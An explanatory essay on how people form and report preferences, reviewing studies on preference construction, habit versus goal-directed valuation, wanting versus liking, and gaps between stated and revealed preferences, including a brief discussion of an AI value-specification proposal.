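Psychologists who think people construct their preferences need to explain what those preferences are constructed from. One answer is that a person deciding between two snacks samples considerations one at a time from memory and what is in front of her. She notices that the crisps are salty, remembers that the biscuits were stale last time, and feels a little hungry. Each consideration pushes a running total towards one snack or the other, and she chooses when the total reaches a threshold. If the snacks are about equally attractive, she takes longer to choose and is more likely to pick the slightly less attractive one.

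The standard version of this model treats the samples as noisy readings of a fixed value. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues tested whether the value itself changes. They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay, from nothing to $3, for each of 60 snacks, then made 210 choices between pairs of them. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

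The researchers then tried to predict each choice from all the person's other choices, leaving out repeats of the same pair. For 26 of the 30 people, this worked better than using the prices they had stated. This could mean that preferences were changing, or only that the stated prices were poor measures of fixed tastes. Better evidence of change comes from 60 pairs that each person saw twice. People were more likely to make the same choice both times if the two occasions were close together. If their tastes had been fixed and they had only made random slips, the gap between the occasions would have made no difference.

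Zylberberg and colleagues described the drift with a rule: a snack gains a fixed amount of value each time someone chooses it and loses the same amount each time someone rejects it. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents. If Ruth starts out valuing crisps at $1.50 and biscuits at $1.40 but picks the biscuits, the rule puts biscuits at $1.58 and crisps at $1.32. Once the researchers had these updated values, the original prices didn't help them predict choices any better. The updated values also explained decision times better than the original prices did, although the researchers hadn't used decision times to calculate them.

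The rule could hold because choosing biscuits makes Ruth like them more, as choice seems to do in the experiments with switched photographs. It could also hold because she was already in the mood for something sweet, and the mood lasted for the next few choices. Zylberberg and colleagues favour the second explanation, in which a frame of mind persists from one decision to the next and affects which considerations come up. This would also explain why the form of a question matters. Asking for a price makes people think about money, so considerations to do with money are more likely to enter the total.

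People can construct an answer in this way from quite stable likes and dislikes. Ruth may have liked salt all her life, and all that changes from minute to minute may be whether she thinks of it.

### Preferences waiting to be discovered

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott, who had tried to make preference reversals disappear, proposed that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them. Someone first facing an unfamiliar task responds impulsively. With practice, feedback and something at stake, she works out what she wants, and her answers become more consistent. On this view, most gaps in people's preferences can be resolved in only one way, because enough experience would lead people to the ranking they had all along.

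The evidence from markets gives Plott some support. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied incentives, repetition and feedback inside and outside markets. Collins and James (2015) credit these factors with making reversals less common. In some experiments, the reversals that remained after repetition went equally often in both directions, as random errors would. Collins and James attribute reversals to a combination of the response format and randomness in people's choices.

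But people in a market may be learning from one another what a good is worth, which would make their answers more consistent whether or not they had any preference to discover. The Amsterdam experimenters had their participants trade bottles of wine with one another, then asked again for their lowest selling price. A person's price differed from her group's average by €2.06 before trading and by €1.64 afterwards. The prices would have had no particular reason to converge if each person had been discovering her own taste in wine, so the traders seem to have been learning from one another.

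In 2008, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson made a different case against construction, arguing that people have *inherent* preferences, even for things they have never encountered. Someone who has never tasted a mango may already be disposed to love it, and if she isn't, clever wording won't make her love it. Experiments on construction mostly ask people to compare options on paper, where context has the most influence. Inherent preferences become apparent when people eat the mango or live in a flat they have chosen.

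Simonson's argument is persuasive about tastes, but it is less reassuring for someone conducting a survey. A disposition to enjoy mangoes doesn't help Ruth say in advance whether she would like one. Her answer may be a guess even though the preference is real.

### Asking again

People often give the same answers about their values on different days, which they would not do if they made up those values from nothing each time. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank 18 broad values, such as freedom and family security, and then rank them again some weeks later. He reported in 1973 that each person's two rankings typically correlated at between about 0.7 and 0.8. In the choice-blindness experiments, people nearly always repeated their choices between faces when nobody had switched the photographs. People can also keep their moral judgments when challenged, as most students did when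 the interviewer argued against their condemnation of Julie and Mark.

The results on faces and moral verdicts come from single sessions, in which people may remember what they said and want to be consistent. This is less likely to explain Rokeach's result, because few people could reproduce a ranking of 18 items from memory after several weeks.

Even perfectly stable answers don't show that a preference existed before the question, because a person who uses the same faulty method every time will get the same answer. The student who preferred the safer bet chose it all three times and priced it at 400 points all three times, yet the choices and the prices contradicted each other.

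Asking in different ways and checking whether the answers agree is more informative. Morris and colleagues in effect did this when they compared reported weights with fitted ones. The close match for homes would be hard to explain if people had been inventing their priorities separately for each task. The weaker match for films could mean that people constructed more of their preferences when asked, or that they knew their preferences less well.

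### Which answers people make up

People are most likely to construct a value on the spot when they have to state it as a number. When they priced bets, their prices were anchored on the prize. The prices they gave for snacks were a poor guide to which snacks they chose, even though the snacks were familiar. Unfamiliar things are even harder to price, because people have no existing opinion about what something like thirty seconds of screeching is worth.

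Comparisons are more reliable when the options differ in ways people can easily judge. Nearly all the students who couldn't say what a keyboard was worth knew that they wanted it more than the trackball. But comparing very different things, such as a sure rescue and a gamble with 600 lives, can be as uncertain as naming a price. Ruth is partly making this kind of comparison when she says health matters more to her than work. She has no common measure for the two, and if she has never had to give up one for the other, her ranking may depend on whether she is thinking of a bout of flu or a stroke.

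Her attitude to traffic noise is different. She has lived on noisy streets and quiet ones, and if two flats were otherwise identical, she would take the quiet one whenever and however the agent asked. If he asked how much extra rent the quiet was worth, she would probably have to think of a number, and the rent he had just quoted would come to mind first.

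## Does the brain hold several conflicting valuations?

People may contradict themselves, as the student did when he chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, because they work out a fresh answer to each question. They may also do so because the brain values the same act in more than one way. Ruth reaches for a cigarette after dinner, perhaps because smoking then has satisfied her thousands of times, but she would decide against it if she stopped to think about her lungs. An interviewer who asks what she wants would need to know which of these valuations her answer expresses.

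### Three ways to value an act

Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, a review of research on how the brain makes choices, distinguish three kinds of valuation.

*Pavlovian* valuation applies to a small set of evolved responses, such as approaching food or avoiding a threat. Animals can learn to make these responses to new signals, as when pigeons approach a light that predicts food. Rangel and colleagues suggest that Pavlovian valuation may explain why people overeat when food is in front of them. Because other brain systems can interrupt these reflex-like responses, they infer that each response must carry something like a value, which competes with the values of other actions.

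*Habitual* valuation can apply to a large number of actions, but people learn it slowly, by trial and error. The review gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette at particular times of day, such as after a meal. *Goal-directed* valuation is based on the likely results of an action and what those results are worth, as when someone decides what to eat at a new restaurant.

Rangel and colleagues warn that researchers still disagree about how many valuation systems there are, and that the three systems probably share parts of the brain. The best evidence that they are at least partly separate comes from rats. Damage to one region, the infralimbic cortex, prevents rats from forming or using habits.

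### Stored averages and calculated outcomes

Researchers often describe habits as *model-free* valuation, which means valuing an action by a stored average of its past rewards. After each attempt, the average moves part of the way towards the latest reward:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Goal-directed choice corresponds to *model-based* valuation, which means working out an action's likely outcomes and what they are worth now:

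value = sum of (probability of each outcome × its current worth)

Take a hungry rat that gets food on 80% of the occasions when it presses a lever. If food is worth 1 to it, both methods give the lever a value of 0.8. The rat then eats until it is full, so that food is worth 0. The model-based value drops to 0 before the rat touches the lever again, because 0.8 × 0 = 0. The model-free value is still 0.8 and changes only with experience. With a learning rate of 0.2, one more press brings it down to

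0.8 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.64

Each further press removes a fifth of what is left, so the value is about 0.26 after five.

Using the stored average takes little effort because it doesn't require thinking about what will happen next. Ruth can walk to the station without picturing the map, but she may set off along her usual road even on a morning when it is closed.

### Making the reward worthless

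In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test of this difference, the *outcome-devaluation test*. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then either let it eat its fill of the pellets or make it feel sick after eating them, and return it to the lever. They deliver no food during the test, so the rat can't learn the pellets' new value by pressing for them and eating them. Because a model-free value would fall anyway once the pellets stopped coming, researchers compare pressing for a devalued food with pressing for one the rat still wants.

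After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food. After long training they keep pressing for it, which researchers take as evidence of a habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a human version in which people had moderate training on two actions that earned different foods, then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. They then chose the action for that food less often, so their behaviour was still goal-directed.

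### A choice in two steps

The devaluation test shows which method prevails at one moment. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) wanted to measure both methods continuously in the same person. Their 17 participants each played 201 rounds of a game. In each round they chose one of two symbols, which took them to one of two coloured screens, where they chose again and might win money. Each symbol led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other 30%. The chances of winning changed gradually, so participants had to keep learning.

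The informative rounds are those with an unusual transition. Suppose the left symbol usually leads to a green screen, but this time it leads to a blue one, where the player wins. A player who repeats winning choices will choose the left symbol again, but a player who plans will choose the right symbol, because it usually leads to the blue screen.

If every option had a value of 0.5 beforehand, a win counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, then the model-free value of the left symbol rises to 0.6 while that of the right symbol stays at 0.5. The winning option on the blue screen also rises to 0.6. A player who plans calculates:

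Left: (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.53

Right: (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.57

Participants' choices showed both patterns. They tended to repeat a symbol that had led to a win, but less so when the win had followed an unusual transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which each choice depends on a weighted mixture of the model-free and model-based values. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based, though the weights varied a good deal between individuals.

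The researchers also scanned participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with learning from reward, reflected both model-free and model-based values, and it reflected model-based values more strongly in people who planned more. The researchers had expected it to follow model-free values alone, as it should if the habit system were separate and didn't use the game's structure. Daw and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of valuation may be more integrated than in the usual theory.

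The weights can also change within the same person. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original game gave players little financial reason to plan. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report that people plan more or less depending on what the situation demands.

### Habits that would not form

If repetition creates habits in people as it does in rats, long training should make people keep working for rewards they no longer want. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 31 people who had pressed keys for snacks. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) described five attempts to produce the effect, two of which closely copied Tricomi's procedure.

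| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 |
| Winning pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day | 3 days |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less flexible. In the first experiment, after the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, participants cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74% and to the other signal by 2%. In the New York experiment, the three-day group had pressed the keys an average of 8,642 times, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group, but they were just as quick to ease off once they were tired of the snack.

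These failures are weak evidence that people lack habits. Someone who smokes ten cigarettes a day lights about 36,500 in ten years, often while thinking about something else, whereas participants in a laboratory know they are being watched. But the failures make other results harder to interpret. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes, which researchers had tended to attribute to strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think the cause may be weak goal-directed control instead, and the devaluation test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

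Later researchers had more success inducing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' own phones, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the game, and so trained most, were the most likely to stay flexible. In an exploratory analysis, people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed in the devaluation test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits and model-free values are the same thing. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude roughly 30% to 50% of participants and have not yet checked whether the task predicts habits in daily life.

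### Planners with the wrong map

In the two-step game, a participant who plans carefully but misunderstands the rules can look like someone who relies partly on habit. For instance, she may believe that the links between symbols and screens change during the game. When the left symbol takes her to the blue screen and she wins, she infers that left now leads to blue and chooses it again. Although she planned this choice, it matches the model-free prediction.

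Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions planned most of the time and showed little or no sign of simple model-free learning. Some of the instructions used a story to explain the unusual transitions. A 2018 poster by Feher da Silva and Hare, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, describes one version with magic carpets (21 participants) and another with spaceships (24 participants). The researchers also used simulations to show that participants who only plan, but misunderstand the task, can appear to mix planning with model-free learning, and they found that many real participants had misunderstood it. In a preprint of the 2020 paper, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, they call the simple division into two kinds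 of learning inadequate.

The same two researchers showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) that the opposite mistake is also possible, because in some variants of the game a purely model-free learner produces the pattern that usually counts as evidence of planning.

There may also be methods in between. Momennejad (2017) describes one in which a person stores predictions about which situations will follow from an action, but looks up the current value of those situations. Such a person adapts at once when a reward loses its value, but not when the route to it changes, so the devaluation test alone would not distinguish this method from planning. Two experiments found that people adapt in this way.

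People sometimes repeat what worked and sometimes think ahead, but the evidence that two separate systems in the human brain produce these behaviours is much weaker than the figures of 61% and 39% suggest.

### Choosing without values

All these accounts assume that the brain attaches values to things. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that it usually does. They define a value as a single number for how much something is worth, on a scale that covers food, money, leisure and everything else. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, rises and falls with what people and animals seem to prefer, so many neuroscientists believe that this region represents such numbers. But Hayden and Niv point out that attention and planned movements also vary with preference, so the activity might reflect those instead.

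They also argue that people can choose without such numbers. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without calculating what either is worth. Someone comparing bets can check one feature at a time and stop as soon as one bet is clearly better. An animal can also learn to repeat an action that had a good result without storing a figure for how good the action is.

If a single scale determined every choice, different ways of measuring a preference should also agree, but the preference reversals between choices and prices show that they often don't. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but they object to assuming that it does so by default. This is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to infer a person's values from a brain scan, but it doesn't undermine the devaluation results. A rat that stops pressing for food it no longer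 wants is taking account of the outcome in some way, whether or not its brain represents the food's value as a number.

### Wanting and liking

A person can want something more than she enjoys it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated the two in rats by watching their faces, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1989 they reported that after losing nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, rats no longer fed themselves but still showed the usual signs of pleasure at sugar. Researchers later found that mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food but did not seem to like it more.

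Berridge calls this kind of wanting *incentive salience*. It makes a cue, such as an open packet of cigarettes, attractive and hard to ignore. Pleasure depends on other parts of the brain, including small "hedonic hotspots" that add enjoyment to a sensation. *The Addict in Us all* contrasts incentive-salience desires with cognitive desires, which a person can adopt as goals.

"Do you want a cigarette?" is an ambiguous question. It could mean whether Ruth feels drawn to the packet, expects to enjoy smoking, or thinks a cigarette would be a good thing to have, and her truthful answers could differ. An economist who observes only her purchases learns mainly whether she feels drawn to cigarettes. Hayden and Niv note that neuroeconomics infers worth from choices, so it measures only wanting and leaves out liking.

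### Moral habits

Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013 that the same division helps explain moral judgment. On his account, people dislike some acts, such as shoving someone, because those acts have had bad results in the past. They also judge acts by the results they expect this time. These two evaluations usually agree, but they conflict when pushing one man off a footbridge would save five people. *Models of morality* gives a similar account, in which "push person" has a low stored value. It also adds Pavlovian valuation, which makes people automatically recoil from things they find aversive.

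In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and other colleagues asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as hitting an experimenter's false leg with a hammer. Participants knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same thing. This looks like a response to the act itself, though it could also come from imagining the injury a real blow would cause.

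The theory fits the finding that many people judge harm more harshly when it involves physical contact, though some reject the distinction once they notice it. But a person who plans can also object to the act itself. If Ruth counts "I killed a man with my own hands" as an outcome and gives it a very low value, model-based valuation will rank pushing below not pushing. The formula doesn't limit what can count as an outcome, so we can't use it to decide whether only the number of deaths matters.

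### A hidden set of values

If people have several valuations, one of them may be what they really want. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explored this idea in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They worried that a machine powerful enough to achieve almost any goal could cause a disaster if its designers gave it a goal slightly different from what people want. The designers would therefore need an accurate description of human values.

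Muehlhauser and Helm didn't think people could give an account of their values by introspection. They cited choice blindness, split-brain patients and the effects of smells on moral judgment, though the smell findings have fared badly in later studies. They also didn't think AI designers could simply infer values from behaviour. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, so that a person always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Nobody's choices fit one perfectly, because people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

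They then suggested a way round the problem. Perhaps people choose inconsistently because several valuation systems compete, and we would endorse only one of them if we understood our brains better. The model-free system repeats whatever worked before, even in a situation that barely resembles the earlier one. The model-based system evaluates actions by where they will lead. Each person might therefore have something like a "hidden" utility function in the model-based system, which is hard to see in her behaviour because the other systems also influence what she does.

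Earlier computer scientists had treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm proposed treating them as interference from the other valuation systems, which neuroscientists might one day be able to predict and subtract. They presented this as a possible preliminary step, after which designers would still have to work out what people would want under better conditions, as ideal-preference theories of value require.

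### Do competing systems cause the inconsistency?

Some inconsistent choices probably do come from conflict between valuation systems. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* notes that brain-imaging studies of framing regularly find activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, and that monkeys show similar biases. The word "die" may trigger a Pavlovian withdrawal that "saved" does not.

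But people also contradict themselves while deliberating. The student who overpriced the riskier bet reached that price by working through the odds aloud. Few people can have a habit of choosing between programmes to fight an epidemic, yet the wording strongly affects their choice. Even by comparing carefully, Ruth could prefer one flat to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This could happen if she gave equal importance to size, kitchen and quiet, and chose whichever of two flats was better on more of them. That rule is close to a shortcut that Morris and colleagues allowed for in their housing study.

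| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | best | middle | worst |
| Flat B | worst | best | middle |
| Flat C | middle | worst | best |

B beats A on kitchen and quiet, C beats B on size and quiet, and A beats C on size and kitchen. No utility function can describe these choices, because B would need a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C. The inconsistency doesn't come from a habit that could be subtracted from the choices.

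Goals can conflict as well. Rangel and colleagues describe a dieter at a party who is offered a dessert she has never tried. Because the dessert is new to her, she probably evaluates it by its expected outcomes, but she may still be torn between its taste and its effect on her health. They suggest that two goal-directed systems could be in conflict. If so, isolating the goal-directed, or model-based, part of her brain would not remove the conflict.

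### Does planning supply ends?

The model-based formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by its worth. Planning can improve the probabilities, for example by reminding Ruth that smoking causes cancer, but the worth has to come from another source. If Ruth gives cigarettes a high worth, planning makes her better at getting them. When the corner shop is shut, she uses sophisticated model-based planning to satisfy her craving. She remembers that the petrol station across town stays open late, drives there, and buys chewing gum so that her sister won't smell the smoke.

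Experiments on planning mostly test how people pursue a goal, not how they came to have it. In the two-step game, for example, everyone wants money because the researchers made it the prize. Rangel and colleagues list as an open question how the goal-directed system assigns value to outcomes.

In 1992 Bernard Balleine reported that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. They seem to have needed to taste it in that state to learn that it was worth less. So the value we give something when planning may depend on direct experience. Similarly, however carefully she thinks ahead, Ruth may underrate her health because she has never been seriously ill.

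Muehlhauser and Helm could reply that it doesn't matter where the worth of each outcome comes from, as long as the model-based system contains it. This would save part of their proposal. Rangel and colleagues say the orbitofrontal cortex might link outcomes with their values, so such stored values may exist, though Hayden and Niv dispute this interpretation. But the claim that people would endorse these values would then need support other than the sophistication of planning, because a vengeful person can plan as well as a kind one.

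People also endorse some of what they do without planning. Ruth never smokes near her sister's baby, a habit she picked up by imitating her mother and would be sorry to lose. An honest shopkeeper gives the right change without calculating what he could gain by cheating, and most of us would think less of him if he calculated first. A description of his values that left out everything model-free would omit something he cares about. Habits are a poor guide when circumstances have changed, but plans can be just as bad when the planner has forgotten an important consequence.

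### Which valuation does an answer express?

When Ruth says that health matters most to her, she might be drawing on the same valuation that guides her plans. If so, her answer would be a better clue to her goals than her after-dinner cigarette. Some evidence suggests that planning and speech share information. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) conclude that people plan in the tasks studied mainly when they have explicit knowledge of how the task works. Hayden and Niv note that neuroeconomists generally regard value-based choice as explicit and conscious.

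But knowing how a game works means knowing what leads to what, which is separate from how much the results are worth. Ruth can recite the medical risks of smoking accurately whether or not she cares about them. People can also have knowledge that they don't use. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) found in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* that participants' mouse movements reflected an understanding of a task's structure that their choices did not. An answer about values may also come from neither kind of valuation. Ruth may be repeating what she has always said about herself, or saying what she thinks a sensible person would say.

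The New York snack experiment came close to testing the connection. Participants rated how much they wanted each snack before and after eating one of them until they were tired of it. Their ratings for that snack fell, in line with its current worth. But their key presses also followed its current worth, because the long training had failed to create a habit. The two valuations therefore agreed, so the experiment couldn't show which one the ratings followed.

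The phone game did produce habits, so it offers a better test. Researchers could devalue a reward, ask players how much they want it, and see whether those who keep working for it say they no longer want it. If they do, their answers follow the reward's current value even though their actions don't. If they say they still want it, they may be reporting the habit or inferring a desire from their own behavior.

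## Why do people say they value one thing and choose another?

If Ruth values a cigarette differently by habit than when she plans, she will sometimes say one thing and do another. People also act against their stated values when habit isn't involved. For example, someone might say she would pay £12 for a new gadget and then refuse to buy it at £11. The size of the gap between what people say and what they do depends a good deal on what researchers ask about, and some of its causes have little to do with what people value.

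### Prices on paper and prices at the till

The gap is easiest to measure with money. Researchers ask some people what they would hypothetically pay for a product, and ask others the same question when their answers can commit them to spending real money. Economists call the difference between the two groups' answers *hypothetical bias*. To find out what people will really pay, many researchers use a buyer's version of the rule that Lichtenstein and Slovic used for selling bets. Under this rule, people do best to name exactly what the product is worth to them.

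Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies with more than 24,000 hypothetical prices and 20,000 real ones. The hypothetical prices were 21% higher on average, so people who would really pay £10 for a product would say they'd pay about £12.10. The gap was wider for expensive products, perhaps because people can name a price they couldn't afford.

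Researchers can ask people directly what they would pay for a product, or they can have people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and other features, then calculate a price from the choices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the direct question was more accurate by about ten percentage points, even though some marketing textbooks warn against it and recommend the choice method. So choices don't always reveal more than statements, although these choices were hypothetical too.

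People seem to overstate what they would pay by more when the thing is something they don't normally buy. When surveys ask directly what people would pay for something like a cleaner lake, the answers average about twice what people actually pay. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) cites an estimate of three times for studies of stated preferences. Someone who cares about the lake may write down a large figure because the form gives them no other way to say so.

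### Paying to spare a stranger

A much larger gap appeared when people had to choose between money and another person's pain. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and told them that a stranger in another room would receive 20 electric shocks. They could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken it, and the full £1 stopped it altogether. At the end they could multiply whatever they had left by a random number of up to ten. They had met the stranger and felt a mild shock themselves, and they watched a film of the stranger's hand after each decision. (The stranger was an actor and the films were recordings, but the researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up.)

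Another 26 people only read a short description and said what they would do. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. Those who faced the real choice kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. The researchers had expected people to keep more when the money and the shocks were real, but 74% of the 88 people they surveyed separately had predicted that participants would keep less.

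The people in the real experiment still cared about the stranger, since they gave up more than a third of their money. The two groups also answered rather different questions. People given the written version said whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, while those in the real task made 20 small decisions, in which they could pay 50p to soften a shock and feel that they had done their share.

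FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more detailed imaginary versions: a longer description, a computer task with all 20 decisions, and a near copy of the real experiment in which 15 people met the stranger and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money the closer the version was to the real experiment. In the near copy they kept about as much as people playing for cash, though a group of 15 is too small to rule out a moderate difference. This counts against the idea that people are generous in imaginary choices only because it costs them nothing, since generosity cost nothing in the near copy too. They seem to have needed a vivid picture of the situation to predict what they would do.

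### Meaning to do something

People's intentions predict their behaviour fairly well. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between stated intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies, which means intentions account for 28% of the variation in behaviour. Attitudes, personality and beliefs about risk all predict behaviour less well.

Someone who has always gone running will both intend to run and do it, so a correlation between the two can't show that intentions cause behaviour. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran therefore pooled 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Strengthening people's intentions evidently changes what they do, but much less than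 it changes what they say they will do.

Most of the gap comes from people who mean to act and don't. In studies of exercise covering nearly 30,000 people, a third of participants had intended to be active and failed, while only 4% did more than they had intended. Nearly half of those who had intended to be active failed to follow through.

Many such failures aren't evidence of what a person values. A woman who forgets to take her pills, for example, may still care about her health. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young people forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else had their attention.

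The best predictor of whether people will carry out an intention is whether they report the same intention when asked again later. Stable intentions have predicted behaviour even six years ahead. People are also more likely to follow through on intentions that come from their own beliefs and feelings than on those that come from social pressure. For exercise, *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) also links follow-through to commitment, a lack of competing goals and confidence in being able to do it. Sheeran and Webb found that such confidence made no consistent difference across behaviours in general.

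### The partner people describe

Preferences for partners are harder to study than preferences for gadgets, because people can't just get a partner with the traits they list. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (2024), Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how desirable they found 35 traits in an ideal partner. Participants then rated their partner on the same traits or, if they were single, the person they most wanted to be with. They also said how strongly they felt about that person.

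As a group, people were roughly right about what attracts them. The traits they called most desirable were mostly the ones that best predicted their feelings. But "a good lover" ranked twelfth among the stated ideals and was the best predictor. People also underrated a nice body and smelling good, and overrated patience and being a good listener.

These rankings call for some caution because the same person rated both her partner's traits and her own feelings. She may call her partner a good lover because she loves him. The researchers also asked about education, which is less open to wishful thinking, and stated ideals predicted feelings about as weakly for education as for most other traits.

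Individual differences were much harder to predict. On average, when a partner scored one standard deviation higher on a trait, participants' feelings were 0.27 standard deviations warmer. If people know their own tastes, this effect should be larger for those who say the trait matters to them. It was, but only just:

effect of the trait = 0.27 + 0.04 × stated importance

Stated importance is measured in standard deviations above or below average. Suppose Ruth is one standard deviation above average in how much she says she wants an intelligent partner, and her sister is one below. On the average figures, intelligence would affect Ruth's feelings by 0.31 and her sister's by 0.23, a change of 0.04 per standard deviation. People's statements best predicted how much a trait mattered to them when the trait was religion, where the change was 0.13.

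Small effects add up over many traits. Eastwick and colleagues also measured how closely a partner matched a person's whole list of 35 ideals, after subtracting what people in general want and what partners are generally like. This match predicted the person's feelings about the partner with a coefficient of 0.19, or 0.11 under a stricter correction. Without the subtraction, the coefficient was 0.37, but that figure includes ideals that nearly everyone shares, such as honesty.

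To test whether people adjust their ideals to fit whomever they end up with, the researchers followed single Americans for about three and a half months. For the 189 who found a partner in that time, the ideals they had stated beforehand predicted their feelings about that partner with a coefficient of 0.24. For those who stayed single, ideals hardly predicted their feelings about the person they most desired.

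These results are poor compared with the close match between stated and fitted weights when people chose homes. But those participants had a table of nine attributes in front of them and a hundred choices to learn from, while most people get far less practice at choosing a romantic partner.

### What people read and what they want to read

Social media companies can learn what will hold a user's attention without asking her. In early 2023, Twitter's algorithm chose which tweets to show people partly by predicting whether they would reply, repost or linger. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets mixed together and said, for each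 tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

Twitter users rated the tweets selected by the algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose for them.

The political tweets the algorithm selected were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, which may explain why people engaged with tweets they didn't want. Someone who replies to an insult wanted to answer it once she had read it, but she may well have preferred never to see it.

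Milli and colleagues also worked out what each user would have seen if Twitter had shown her the ten tweets she said she wanted most. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so what people say they want can be partisan too. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side.

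### Sorting the causes

People may claim to care more about kindness than looks because it sounds better. This is probably part of the reason the partners they choose don't match their stated preferences, but it is hard to separate from not knowing what they want. *Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, a study of Chinese students, points out that shared values and responsibility are easy to name in advance, while attraction may depend on a particular person's voice or manner. In the experiment with shocks, participants who felt watched did not keep significantly less money, but only 15 participants answered the question about feeling watched.

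Someone who names an imaginary price won't have to pay it, so she doesn't have to think about what else she could buy. Researchers have tried to correct for this by warning people, before they answer, that most people overstate what they would pay. Xhakollari and colleagues looked closely at 12 studies that tested such warnings, and only three clearly found that they worked. If people overstated their prices only because they hadn't thought about the money, the warnings should have worked more reliably.

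People may have different information when they choose than when they say what they value. Ruth may tell an agent that she wants a quiet flat, then take one on a busy road because she sees how light the kitchen is. Her priorities may be the same as before, but she has learned something new about the flat. People can also have less information when they choose, as when a survey explains the risks of a product and the packaging in the shop doesn't.

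*Wrong forecasts of feelings.* Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author on the 1977 introspection paper, later studied with Daniel Gilbert how well people predict their own emotions. In a 1998 study with colleagues, young academics expected to be much happier in the years after getting a permanent post than after being refused one. But former colleagues who had got the post were not noticeably happier than those who had been refused. Wilson and Gilbert think people concentrate on the event and forget the rest of their lives. Football fans made more moderate predictions of how a match result would affect them when they were first asked to think about how they would spend the following days.

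Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that much of the error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from how researchers word the questions. Someone predicting how she will feel if her team loses probably imagines herself thinking about the defeat, but days later the researchers ask her how happy she is in general. When Levine and colleagues asked about the defeat both times, people's predictions were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error also appears in studies that avoid this problem.

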